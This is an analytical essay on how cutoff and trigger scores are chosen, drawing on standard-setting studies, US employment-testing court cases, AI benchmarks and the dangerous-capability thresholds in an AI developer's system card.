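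On the main set of attempts, the original score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.766. This is reasonable evidence that orderly attempts succeed more often, but not that a cutoff of 47 separates lucky successes from sound ones. The researchers chose that cutoff to separate successes from failures, and on a different score. They acknowledge that their other cutoff, a score of 70 for an "ideal" success, is a reporting convention. Neither cutoff matters much here, because the study also ranks the models by average quality, which doesn't use one. But changing the cutoff of 47 would change the headline figure of 10.7% lucky successes.

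J can also be the right choice when it follows from the purpose of the measurement. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) considers the use of AI judges, models that grade other models' responses, to compare how often different models break a rule. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. A judge with a higher J therefore shrinks real differences less, so *Balanced Accuracy* recommends choosing judges and their thresholds by J.

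One of their examples shows that the best judge depends on the purpose. Among 1,000 responses with 83 violations, judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. A has the higher J, but B makes a larger share of correct decisions. Suppose a company wanted to use one of the judges to block bad responses rather than to compare models. A would catch 16 more violations than B but raise 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. The company should choose A if it thinks a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and B if it thinks a missed violation is less than four times as bad. Even *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, which teaches clinicians to use Youden's index, calls the question of which error matters more "a clinical decision, not a statistical one".

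### Why AI developers can't simply use the formula

The formula requires the score curves of harmless and dangerous models, and a developer has few models to estimate them from. Swets and colleagues discuss a study with 200 mammograms, half used to build a prediction rule and half to check it, and consider even that barely enough for reliable results. A developer's models are also not a random sample, since each one tends to build on the last. The invented example avoids the problem by assuming two normal curves with equal spread. Real score curves might be lopsided or differ in spread, which would move the best cut.

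The share of dangerous models is even harder to estimate. In the invented example, suppose everyone agrees that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of models are dangerous, the best trigger is 68, which misses 62% of the dangerous models. If 30% are dangerous, the best trigger is 43, which flags 75% of the harmless ones. Past models are a poor guide to the share because a new model may be much more capable. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply the same theory to the standards of evidence that scientists use, conclude that nobody can settle where a threshold belongs without information about base rates.

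In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as "contested and largely unmeasured". Kaur also calculates how little some evaluations should change people's beliefs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and tries 520 prompts without getting any. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. With evidence this weak, the decision depends almost entirely on the initial estimate and the consequences of a wrong decision.

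Developers also can't wait to see which models are dangerous, whereas doctors can confirm a cancer by surgery or autopsy, and engineers can destroy a test specimen to check it for cracks. Developers can instead use trials and risk models to estimate harm, but these estimates add their own uncertainty.

A developer could also ask experts to sort models into dangerous and harmless, but the cutoff score would depend on how they sorted the doubtful ones. *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (Shepard, 1980) describes this problem in schools. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers sort students they know into those who have mastered a subject and those who haven't, and the passing score is set where the two groups' score curves cross. If teachers count doubtful students as non-masters, the passing score rises. On one mathematics test for 11th-graders in New Jersey, the two groups' scores overlapped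 so much that the statistically chosen passing score would have passed every student.

The formula, like Kane's regression method, also needs someone to set a standard on the outcome first. Shepard makes this point about methods that minimise losses from errors. Danger, like mastery, comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much help with a weapon makes a model "dangerous" before anyone can count misses. The invented example skips this choice of a capability threshold by treating the two groups as given.

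For these reasons, a developer usually can't defend its trigger score by showing that it minimises expected cost. Citing the evaluation's accuracy, which is easier to document, doesn't solve this problem, because accuracy enters the formula only through the spread of the scores and the distance between the two averages. These determine how far the base rate and the costs move the best trigger from the midpoint. If dangerous models averaged 80 instead of 65, the AUC would rise to 0.98, and the best triggers for base rates of 1% and 30% would be about 12 points apart instead of 25. With a more accurate evaluation, the developer still has to guess the base rate, but a wrong guess does less harm.

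The formula can still be useful without exact inputs. Smits notes that a rough judgement about which error is worse may be enough to start with, and Shepard advises trying several plausible ratios, such as 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, to see how much the results change. In the invented example, with one model in ten dangerous, going from the first ratio to the second lowers the trigger from 67.5 to 65 and the miss rate from 60% to 49%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends assessing a classifier over a limited range of thresholds when people know roughly, but not exactly, which one is right. A developer could do this before testing begins, in line with the advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* to agree on thresholds when designing an evaluation instead of debating them after the results are in.

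If critics assume a shape for the score curves, they could also use the formula to work out what would justify an existing trigger. In the example, a trigger of 65 makes sense if one model in ten is dangerous and a miss is about 3 times as bad as a false alarm, or if one in a hundred is dangerous and a miss is about 32 times as bad. Critics could then argue about whether either combination is believable.

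## Studies that kept the test and moved the passing score

A good test does not determine its own passing score, since two careful ways of setting one can give different results. Researchers can check this by keeping the questions and changing only the procedure for setting the score. On an American accountancy exam, about 31% of candidates would have reached the passing scores set by one procedure, and about 50% would have reached those set by another.

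### Two procedures on one accountancy exam

Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, compared two ways of setting the passing score on part of the American accountants' licensing exam. She split 16 practising accountants into two panels of eight. Before they separated, all 16 discussed the same written description of a minimally competent accountant, so both the test and the performance standard were the same for each panel.

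In the Direct Consensus method, panellists work through small groups of questions, sorted by topic. Each panellist writes down how many questions in each group a just-competent candidate would answer correctly. The panellists see the totals, discuss them, revise their figures, and then try to agree on one passing score. In the Item Cluster method, panellists look at the answers of 17 to 20 candidates to each group of questions and rate each candidate's set of answers on a six-point scale from "hopeless" to "exceptional". The researcher then works out the passing score, for example by averaging the scores of the candidates whom panellists rated just above or just below the borderline.

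Each panel used one method in the morning, on a set of 46 questions, and the other in the afternoon, on a set of 45. The Item Cluster rows show ranges because Pitoniak calculated the passing score in three ways from the same ratings.

| Panel | Questions | Method | Passing score | Share of questions correct | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Morning set | Item Cluster | 27.5 to 28.2 out of 46 | 60–61% | 49–52% |
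| B | Morning set | Direct Consensus | 34 out of 46 | 74% | 27% |
| A | Afternoon set | Direct Consensus | 30 out of 45 | 67% | 35% |
| B | Afternoon set | Item Cluster | 26.3 to 26.8 out of 45 | 58–59% | 48–50% |

No panel used both methods on the same questions, so the gap on either set could partly reflect a difference between the panels. But Panel B set both the highest and the lowest passing score, so it can't simply have been stricter. Each panel required more correct answers when it used Direct Consensus, and on each set of questions, the panel using Direct Consensus required more than the other panel. The study had only 16 accountants and one exam, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

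Pitoniak estimated the pass rates by assuming that candidates' scores followed a normal curve. The two methods' average pass rates differed by 19 percentage points, so if 40,000 people took the exam, 7,600 more would pass under one method than under the other.

A rumour may explain part of the gap. During Panel B's morning session, the organisers noticed that some members expected candidates to get about 75% of the questions right, apparently because they thought this was official policy for the exam. The panel settled on 74%. In the afternoon, the organisers dealt with the same belief much earlier in the session, and Panel A settled on 67%. So a customary figure like the electricians' 70% can carry over into the result of a formal procedure, especially if panellists can see the percentage they are heading for. Aiming for 75% would be harder with the Item Cluster method, because panellists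 only rate sets of answers.

### Why procedures disagree

Some procedures push passing scores in a predictable direction. In the Nedelsky method, which dates from 1954, a panellist reads a multiple-choice question and crosses out the answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. The method assumes that the candidate then guesses among the rest, so on a four-option question the candidate's chance of being right can only be 25%, 33%, 50% or 100%.

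Suppose a panellist thinks a borderline candidate has an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. With the Angoff method, where panellists estimate the chance directly, the passing score would be 8. With the Nedelsky method, panellists mark the wrong answers the candidate could rule out, so they can't record 80%. Leaving one wrong answer unmarked on every question gives a passing score of 5, and leaving none gives 10. Shepard reports in her 1980 review that studies consistently found lower passing scores with the Nedelsky method than with other methods based on judging the questions. The restriction on the available percentages could produce that result even if panellists had the same candidate in mind.

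The passing score set by the bookmark method also depends on a choice unrelated to the quality of the test. Panellists receive the questions in order of difficulty and mark the point up to which a borderline candidate would probably answer correctly. If they leave the bookmark in the same place, defining "probably" as a 67% chance gives a higher passing score than defining it as a 50% chance. Pitoniak lists the effect of this choice among the questions researchers had yet to investigate.

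She also describes an earlier study in which Mills and colleagues tried the Item Cluster method on the accountancy exam and found that it gave lower passing scores than the Angoff method. The "body of work" method, in which panellists read everything a student wrote instead of judging separate questions, often gives higher passing scores than other methods.

How the passing score is calculated from the panel's judgements seems to matter less than the task panellists are given. Pitoniak calculated the Item Cluster passing score in three ways, and the results differed by less than one question. Plake and Hambleton, whose work she reviews, also got similar results from two calculations on a science test from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme. In the accountancy study, the large differences appeared when panellists had to do a different task.

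Different procedures sometimes give similar passing scores, and two panels using the same procedure can agree closely on one exam but not on another. In a certification study by Sireci, Hambleton and colleagues, two panels using Direct Consensus came within one point of each other, while their Angoff results were three points apart. Pitoniak's two Direct Consensus panels differed by four points. A board that wants to know how much its passing score depends on the panel therefore has to convene a second panel for its own exam.

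### When a different passing score matters little

Two passing scores lead to different decisions only about people who score between them, and the accountancy study had many such people. On the morning questions, candidates averaged about 28 out of 46, with a standard deviation of about 10, so both passing scores were close to the middle of the distribution. For each extra correct answer a panel required, nearly another 4% of all candidates would have failed.

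Suppose instead that candidates had averaged 41, with a standard deviation of 3. About 99% of them would have passed at 34, and nearly all at 28. The two panels would have disagreed just as much about what competence requires, but either passing score would have produced almost the same results.

A gap between two passing scores is harder to interpret when it is small compared with the error in each person's score. If two procedures give passing scores of 70 and 72 and the standard error is 4 points, a board would struggle to defend treating people who score 70 differently from people who score 72. But the choice of passing score could still change how many people pass. Pitoniak calculates that a difference of 2 percentage points in the pass rate would affect 800 people out of 40,000.

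The consequences of a wrong decision matter too. Shepard distinguishes tests that teachers use to decide what a pupil should study next from tests that certify people to the outside world. A teacher who moves a pupil on too early can notice the mistake within days and go back over the topic. A licensing board may never learn that it refused someone who would have been a good accountant, because that person never practises.

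### Which passing score was right

Pitoniak compared her two methods, Direct Consensus and Item Cluster, using Kane's three kinds of support: procedure, internal consistency and comparison with outside information. The evidence was mixed. Eleven of the 15 panellists who finished the day would have recommended Direct Consensus if the exam could use only one method, and it took about 60% as long as Item Cluster. But Item Cluster was more consistent, with its two panels differing by at most 3 percentage points in the share of questions they required for a pass, compared with 7 for Direct Consensus.

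Panellists' confidence is limited evidence that a passing score is valid. Pitoniak describes work by Hambleton and Plake on certifying teachers, in which panellists were highly confident in a passing score that let candidates make up for weak answers with strong ones, even though their questionnaire replies indicated that they wanted candidates to have to pass certain exercises outright.

Pitoniak concluded that the evidence ruled out neither method, though the outside comparison seemed to favour Direct Consensus. In recent years between 24% and 28% of candidates had passed this part of the accountancy exam, which is closer to the 27% and 35% that Direct Consensus would have passed than to the Item Cluster method's figure of about 50%. But the real pass rate resulted from an earlier passing score, which she says had a complicated policy history, and matching it supports the new score only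 if the old one was right.

Her study is good evidence that an exam doesn't determine its passing score. The average pass rate went from 50% to 31% with no change in the exam or in the description of a competent accountant. Someone could object that one of the methods was faulty. To find out which, the board could study how well accountants who scored between 28 and 34 do their jobs.

Agreement between the two methods would have been only modest support for the result. Both panels could have held the same mistaken belief about 75%, and methods that let them act on it would have produced the same wrong answer.

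The board may still have good reason to use a passing score. Some of Glass's critics argued that a flawed standard is better than none, because a good test with an arbitrary passing score can still lead to better decisions than no test. Shepard accepts this only where people will make pass/fail decisions anyway and the benefits of the standard outweigh the harm from wrong decisions. A licensing board plausibly meets both conditions. She adds that judging a school or a teaching programme may not require a passing score, because other summaries of the results can be more informative.

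### Moving the cutoff on an AI benchmark

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag for under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. An AI judge scores each part of the finished work from 1 to 5, and the overall score is a weighted average of these scores. An attempt passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3.

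The researchers then recalculated the results with cutoffs from 75% to 95%, using 1,463 attempts by 19 agents, each a particular model running in particular software. The table's count of agents that pass more than half the tasks is based on the published pass rates. The last column compares the agents' order at each cutoff with their order at 85%, where 1 means an identical order.

| Cutoff | Attempts that pass | Pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents that pass more than half the tasks | Agreement with the 85% ranking |
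|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 11 of 19 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 7 of 19 | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 2 of 19 | 1 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | None | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | None | 0.87 |

The share of attempts that pass falls by more than four-fifths between the lowest cutoff and the highest, while the ranking changes much less. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 has or ties for the highest pass rate at every cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes passing harder for every agent, and two agents swap places only if one of them had more attempts just above the old cutoff. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Terra 52% to 48% at a cutoff of 75%, but lost 25% to 30% at 85%.

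Whether the cutoff matters therefore depends on the decision. A company that wants the best agent can choose Opus or Fable without worrying much about whether 80% or 85% is the right cutoff. But if it let agents work unsupervised when they passed more than half the tasks, it would approve eleven agents at a cutoff of 75%, two at 85% and none at 90%. The cutoff also matters to a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because knowing that the model ranks third would not answer that question.

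Huang and colleagues checked their scoring carefully. The AI judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and the full evaluation caught 91% of the citation and factual errors that the researchers planted. These results are good reasons to trust the scores, but they don't support a cutoff of 85% over one of 75%. The researchers explain that 85% corresponds to an average of 4.25 out of 5, so much of the work has to match the description of a top score. Tying the cutoff to a description of quality is better than picking a round number, but it doesn't show whether users would find work that scores 80% unsatisfactory.

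The cutoff also affects how the main result sounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that consistently complete work "remains uncommon", meaning that only about a third of attempts pass. With a cutoff of 75%, more than half would pass. The researchers published the pass rates for every cutoff they tried, so readers can check this.

### A cutoff taken from physicians' answers

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) took their cutoff from data on human performance. Their benchmark contains 2,500 medical cases from Chinese clinical practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer lists the symptoms that call for emergency care. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero. One that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, gets (*s* − 9)/21 of the full mark, so meeting 10 criteria gives about 5% and meeting all 30 gives 100%.

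To choose the cutoff, the researchers picked 285 cases at random and asked physicians from leading hospitals to write answers. A separate group of physicians scored these answers against the same criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the researchers rounded to 10.

The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit. Either many physicians gave poor answers, or an answer can miss the cutoff and still be good enough. The researchers cite the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods as precedents, but panellists in those methods judge whether each performance or candidate is adequate. Here the physicians counted how many criteria each answer met, and the average became the cutoff without anyone deciding that an average answer was adequate. The cutoff is an expert baseline. Zheng and colleagues describe it as "not a universal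 clinical safety threshold" and say that nobody should use the resulting score as a pass/fail rule for putting a model into clinical use.

A comparison with the models' answers supports their caution. Two groups of physicians scored answers from 11 models on 250 cases, and judged that they met 51% and 54% of the criteria. Physicians' own answers to the 285 calibration cases had met only 34%. The comparison is rough because the cases were different. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the models are safer than physicians, because the criteria reward points that an answer states explicitly, and a busy physician may leave many of them out.

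The ranking of the 11 models hardly depends on the cutoff. At every reported alternative between 6 and 16, the same three models rank highest, and the rank correlation with the original order is at least 0.96. This is reassuring for anyone comparing models, but it isn't evidence for a cutoff of 10, since 6 or 16 would have produced nearly the same ranking.

The ranking is stable, but the choice of grader still matters. Physicians scored the answers that determined the cutoff, while the researchers used GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, for the main results. On the 250 cases, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the criteria as met by the models' answers, or about 11 out of 30, while the two groups of physicians marked about 15 and 16. A model's answer may therefore have to meet about 14 criteria by the physicians' grading to get 10 from GPT-5.1. The same cutoff then represents a different level of performance,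 as it did when the electricians' board replaced its hardest questions.

Zheng and colleagues consider the stricter grader an advantage because it gives a conservative estimate of how much the models cover. That is reasonable for a benchmark where a high score is good news. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same mismatch would be a risk. If a developer set its trigger from human experts' scores and then used a stricter AI grader on new models, every model would get a lower score than the experts would have given it, and a dangerous one could stay below the trigger.

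## Court cases that accepted the test and examined the passing score

Jordan (2004), in *United States v. State of Delaware*, ruled that the Delaware State Police had screened recruits with a valid and reliable exam but had set its passing score impermissibly high. The judge examined the passing score separately because it is part of the hiring practice that an employer may have to justify under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. If women or Black applicants fail a test at a markedly higher rate than others, the employer must show that its practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, even if the employer never meant to discriminate.

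### The minimum-qualifications standard

The standard that Jordan applied comes from *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Delaware. Philadelphia's transit authority, SEPTA, required applicants to its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. According to the opinion, an exercise physiologist named Paul Davis recommended this requirement. He had asked twenty experienced officers how much exertion the job required, and they thought it reasonable to expect a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected this as too low because he believed anyone could do it. A run that anyone could pass would be useless for screening, but that doesn't show that officers need to run faster.

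Davis first settled on an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. He then decided that 42.5, the level needed to finish the run in time, would meet SEPTA's goals without excluding so many women. Even so, only 12% of women passed, compared with almost 60% of men.

The trial judge upheld the run, relying on statistics that linked aerobic capacity to arrests and commendations. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that a cutoff with a discriminatory effect must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". SEPTA therefore had to connect its cutoff of 42.5 to a standard from outside the test, namely the level of performance that the job demanded.

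SEPTA won the second time. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, Barry (2002), writing for two of the three appeal judges, relied on a study of 12 job standards. The success rate on these standards was 70% to 90% for people who passed the run and 5% to 20% for people who failed it. The women who had sued argued that the cutoff couldn't be a minimum if some people below it could still do critical parts of the job. Barry answered that by this logic even a 1% chance of success would be enough, and took "minimum qualifications" to mean "likely to be able to do the job". An employer could not demand a predicted success rate of 100%, but it could demand better than 5% to 20%.

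This evidence bears on the cutoff more directly than a correlation does, because it describes performance on either side of the line. But an average for everyone who failed doesn't show how people who just missed 12 minutes would have done. If the researchers had split the group at 12.5 minutes, they might have found a large gap there too. Judge McKee, dissenting, pointed out that serving officers regularly fell short of 42.5 with no demonstrable effect on public safety. SEPTA had hired one woman by mistake after she failed the run, and later nominated her repeatedly for awards.

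### The Delaware exam and the case for 75%

Delaware's exam, called the Alert, has 160 multiple-choice questions on reading and writing. During the disputed years, 1991 to 1998, applicants needed about 75% to remain under consideration. The evidence for the exam itself was reasonable. Applicants who took it twice got similar scores, with a correlation of 0.90, and both sides agreed that it tested skills troopers need. Richard Jeanneret, an expert for the state, had sergeants rate their troopers and compared 190 troopers' ratings with their exam scores. The correlation between exam scores and a combined rating for four skills, including written communication, was about 0.24. Jordan considered this weak but accepted it as evidence of validity.

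None of this supported 75% over any other score, so the experts for the two sides offered separate analyses of the passing score. Their answers ranged from 43% to 81%.

| Analysis | Offered by | Passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Score that would exclude the share of troopers whom supervisors considered deficient | State | 76% |
| Exam score predicted for a trooper with a just-adequate rating | State | 81%, or 72–75% after a correction |
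| The same prediction, lowered so that 95% of such troopers would pass | Federal government | About 66% |
| An expert's opinion of how hard the job's reading and writing is | Federal government | 60% |
| Exam score at which the predicted rating becomes just adequate | Federal government | 43% |

The 76% came from Stephen Wollack, who created the Alert and whose firm develops such tests. He asked supervisors what share of their troopers had unsatisfactory reading and writing skills, and their answers averaged 4.58%. He then found the score that would have excluded the lowest-scoring 4.58% of the troopers hired. But all those troopers had already passed the exam, so his method could not produce a figure below the cutoff it was supposed to check. He also assumed that the lowest scorers were the poor writers, without checking their job performance. Jordan called the method "an elaborate exercise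 in question-begging".

Wollack's results in other states are another reason for doubt. Supervisors in Texas considered 17.6% of officers deficient, compared with 3.9% in Missouri, yet the method gave a slightly lower cutoff for Texas (76.8%) than for Missouri (77.5%).

Jeanneret also estimated how much more valuable recruits would be if the state raised the cutoff. As long as performance tends to rise with exam scores, this kind of calculation always favours a higher cutoff. The Third Circuit had already rejected "more is better" as a basis for a cutoff, and Jordan rejected it here. He added that the Alert covers only part of a trooper's job, so a needlessly high cutoff can exclude people who would have been better troopers overall.

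To justify a cutoff of 75%, the state had to identify the worst performance it could accept, but it had never asked anyone to do so. The sergeants' rating form had levels labelled "Poor", "Expected" and "Outstanding", with an unlabelled level between each pair, and nobody told the sergeants which level was minimally acceptable. In one analysis, Jeanneret counted troopers as satisfactory only if their predicted ratings were in the top half. That line was above the "Expected" level, so a trooper who performed exactly as supervisors expected would have counted as unsatisfactory. A more lenient version counted about the top 85% as satisfactory, but its line was still at the upper edge of "Expected". Even by these inflated definitions, 92.3% of the people selected with a cutoff of 70% would have met expectations.

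In another analysis, Jeanneret used the bottom of the "Expected" level as the minimum. Jordan saw little evidence that troopers below that level lacked the necessary literacy. Thirteen troopers were below it, but only one had a "Poor" rating, and some had scored 85% or more on the exam. The sergeants hadn't given reasons for the low ratings, which might have reflected poor motivation rather than poor reading.

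Starting from this minimum, Jeanneret predicted exam scores from ratings and got 81%. Almost all his data came from people who had passed, so his equation would have predicted more than 75% even for a trooper with a rating of zero. Correcting for the absence of people who had failed lowered the result to between 72% and 75%. Bernard Siskin, the government's statistician, predicted ratings from exam scores instead and got 43%, which he called unreasonable. As in the earlier example of an exam and job ratings, the two directions of regression gave different passing scores, and the difference can be very large when the correlation is as weak as Delaware's.

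### How the judge reached 66 to 70%

Jeanneret's corrected figure was an average, so a cutoff of 75% would fail about half of the applicants who would perform just at the "Expected" level. Siskin proposed lowering the cutoff so that 95% of them would pass. Exam scores typically differed from the prediction by 5.8 percentage points, so he subtracted 1.645 × 5.8 from 75 and got about 66%.

Jordan agreed that failing half of these applicants was unacceptable, but said that Siskin had also chosen his numbers to reach the result he wanted. The same calculation would have given about 68% if Siskin had settled for 90%, and about 62% if he had started from 72%, the bottom of Jeanneret's corrected range.

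The judge also had evidence about people who had failed. The government listed 97 applicants who had failed the Alert in Delaware and then found law enforcement jobs elsewhere. Eleven of them testified that they could handle the reading and writing. About two-thirds of the 97 had scored around 70%, which was evidence against a 75% cutoff but gave little support to the 60% cutoff that another government expert had proposed. In the ratings study, 18 troopers had scored below 75% on their first attempt but were hired later. Fourteen of them were rated "Expected" or better, and the one rated "Outstanding" had failed three times.

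Both sides had asked for guidance on a cutoff, and Jordan concluded that one could reasonably argue for anything from 66% to 70%. He gave no formula for this range, but its lower end matches Siskin's calculation, and its upper end fits the 92.3% figure and the scores of the 97 applicants. The statistical part of the case depends on treating "Expected" as the minimum, which experts on both sides had assumed without asking the sergeants. Jordan had good grounds for rejecting the state's defence of 75%, but his range is a judgement based on the same imperfect data.

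### The same exam in Garland, Texas

Nine days after the Delaware ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas decided another case about the Alert, *United States v. City of Garland, Texas* (2004). The city won and kept its cutoff of 70%. The judge had read Jordan's opinion and wrote that both courts had found the exam valid and reliable, and a cutoff of up to 70% reasonable.

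The two courts agreed on the number but disagreed about the evidence. Garland had first used 70% because it believed state law required it, and Wollack studied whether the figure was reasonable only after the federal government had sued. He used the method that the Jordan court had rejected. Garland's supervisors considered only 2% of officers deficient, too few for a reliable result, so Wollack added data from larger police forces and got a cutoff of 77%, compared with 70% from Garland's data alone. The Texas court accepted his study. It gave little weight to 27 police applicants who had scored below 70% and found jobs elsewhere, because they might have taken easier exams or changed their study habits. The Jordan court had found this kind of evidence persuasive despite similar objections.

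The legal standard was also different, because Texas is outside the Third Circuit. Garland had to show that its practice had a "manifest relationship" to the job and significantly served the city's legitimate needs. It did not have to show that those needs required the practice. One of the government's own experts testified that a cutoff need only be practical and sensible. A court can uphold a passing score on those terms without deciding the minimum the job requires.

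The city had better evidence for a cutoff of 70% on a different exam, given to firefighters in 1992. Its expert convened an Angoff panel, whose estimates gave a passing score of 68.84%, or 71.5% without one outlying panellist. The government objected that some panellists had been confused about which skills the questions measured, but the court accepted the result. The city's cutoff was within two points of the panel's figure, which was based on a judgement about minimal competence.

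### A pass mark older than the exam

Memphis negotiated the passing score for its police lieutenant exam before anyone wrote the exam, so the score could not have been based on evidence about it. *Isabel v. City of Memphis*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, concerns police promotions in 2000. Since 1984, an agreement with the police union had required candidates for lieutenant to score 70 on a written test of job knowledge. The city did not hire a consultant, Mark Jones, to develop the 2000 exam until 1999. Until the questions existed, nobody could know how much a candidate would need to know to score 70.

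Jones had not used a pass mark in 1996, and the union had filed a grievance. While developing the new exam, he asked experienced officers for estimates much like the ones an Angoff panel makes, but the pass mark still came from the agreement.

With a pass mark of 70, 57 of the 120 candidates passed, and Black candidates passed at less than half the rate of white candidates. Jones advised the city to reduce this difference by lowering the mark to 66, roughly one standard error below 70. With that mark, and with credit for nine faulty questions, 98 passed. The lower mark made some allowance for error in the scores, but it didn't show that 70 had been a sensible starting point.

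The court held the city liable, finding that the written test as applied had an unlawful adverse effect on Black candidates. The judge was particularly struck that one candidate scored exactly 66 and ranked 71st after the written test, but finished second once the city had added a video exercise, performance ratings and seniority. With one point less, she would have been eliminated. The court also doubted the exam, because it saw no adequate evidence that people with higher scores would be better lieutenants. The Memphis case is therefore a clear example of an unsupported passing score, but not of one set on a valid test.

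### Limits of the comparison with AI

A court applying Title VII asks whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully. If a badly chosen cutoff excluded every group at the same rate, the employer would not have to defend it under this rule, even if it had no evidence to support it.

The people who bring these cases also object to cutoffs that are too high, on behalf of competent candidates who failed. The AI counterpart of such a candidate is a harmless model that scores above a trigger. The opposite mistake, hiring someone who can't do the job, comes up mainly when the employer defends its cutoff. The courts in Barry and Jordan both gave weight to public safety for this reason, but neither had to decide whether a cutoff was too low. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, missing a dangerous model is usually the more serious mistake. A rule against needlessly strict cutoffs would even count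 against setting a trigger low to leave a safety buffer.

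## Numerical trigger scores in AI developers' safety reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives numerical trigger scores for five evaluations of biological-weapons risk, but ties only one of those scores to an estimate of risk. It bases most of the others on the scores of human experts, and gives no reason for one. Delaware had to defend its 75% passing score in court, but no court had asked Anthropic to defend its triggers, so outsiders have to rely on the reasons the company chose to publish.

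In May 2025, Anthropic was deciding how strongly to protect Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or similar weapons. Level 4 was for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with Level 2 safeguards and Opus 4 with Level 3. It had not established that Opus 4 was over the Level 3 capability threshold, but it could not rule this out.

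### Five evaluations and their triggers

| Evaluation | Design and checks | Trigger | Stated reason for the trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition uplift trial | Groups of 8–10 people wrote plans with or without Claude, and outside specialists graded them | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | The company's threat analysis | Opus 4: 2.53×; Sonnet 4: 1.70× |
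| Long-form virology tasks | Three outside organisations helped develop two tasks, and success required getting every subtask right | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | None | Opus 4: 83% and 72%; Sonnet 4: 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions with text and images; human experts took the same test | 22.1% | The experts' average score | Both models above the trigger |
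| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 33 questions by biosecurity specialists; novices, graduates and PhDs also answered; outside experts graded | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | The model stands in for a novice with AI help; no reason for 27 | Both models: 17 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Four multiple-choice tasks on laboratory biology from a public benchmark with human scores | Human level on all four | Human scores as a reference point | Opus 4: three of four; Sonnet 4: close to human level |

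The second column contains good evidence that the evaluations are valid. Specialists wrote or reviewed the material, several tests cover steps that someone making a weapon would find difficult, and people took three of the tests for comparison. Most of this evidence would be the same if every trigger were twice as high. The human scores are the exception, because they show where a known group of people falls on the scale.

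Anthropic withheld some triggers and results it considered too sensitive to publish, but shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. If the public report gives no reason for a trigger score, the company may still have had one, but the public can't check it.

### A trigger from a threat analysis

In the uplift trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Uplift here is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it.

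According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk, while one of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. This is the best reason the report gives for any of its five triggers, because it is based on harm rather than a customary percentage. But Anthropic did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot see why it produced 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

The two figures also came from a different setting, a "real-world" trial, as Anthropic explained in its report on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic used similar figures for the written exercise, which it considered a much weaker proxy because it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It regarded using similar figures as the conservative choice, presumably because a model may help people less in carrying out a plan than in writing one.

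No model could have reached the higher figure, an uplift of 5, in the written exercise, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also named an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached that either. If it means an average score of 80%, which Anthropic had pre-registered as a sign of Level 3 capability in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, a model could have reached it with an uplift of only 3.2.

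Using the lower figure may not be conservative either. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and each group's rubric score is its chance of getting any one step right. People scoring 25% would get all five steps right about once in 1,000 attempts, and people scoring 63% about once in 10. The success rates differ by a factor of about 100 even though the scores differ by a factor of only 2.5, so a ratio of partial scores can be much smaller than a ratio of successes. This example doesn't estimate how dangerous Opus 4 was, because rubric points aren't really probabilities and every participant in the trial made critical errors.

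Opus 4's result was also close enough to 2.8 for small changes to matter. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been almost 2.9. Anthropic gives both groups' averages as plus or minus 13 points.

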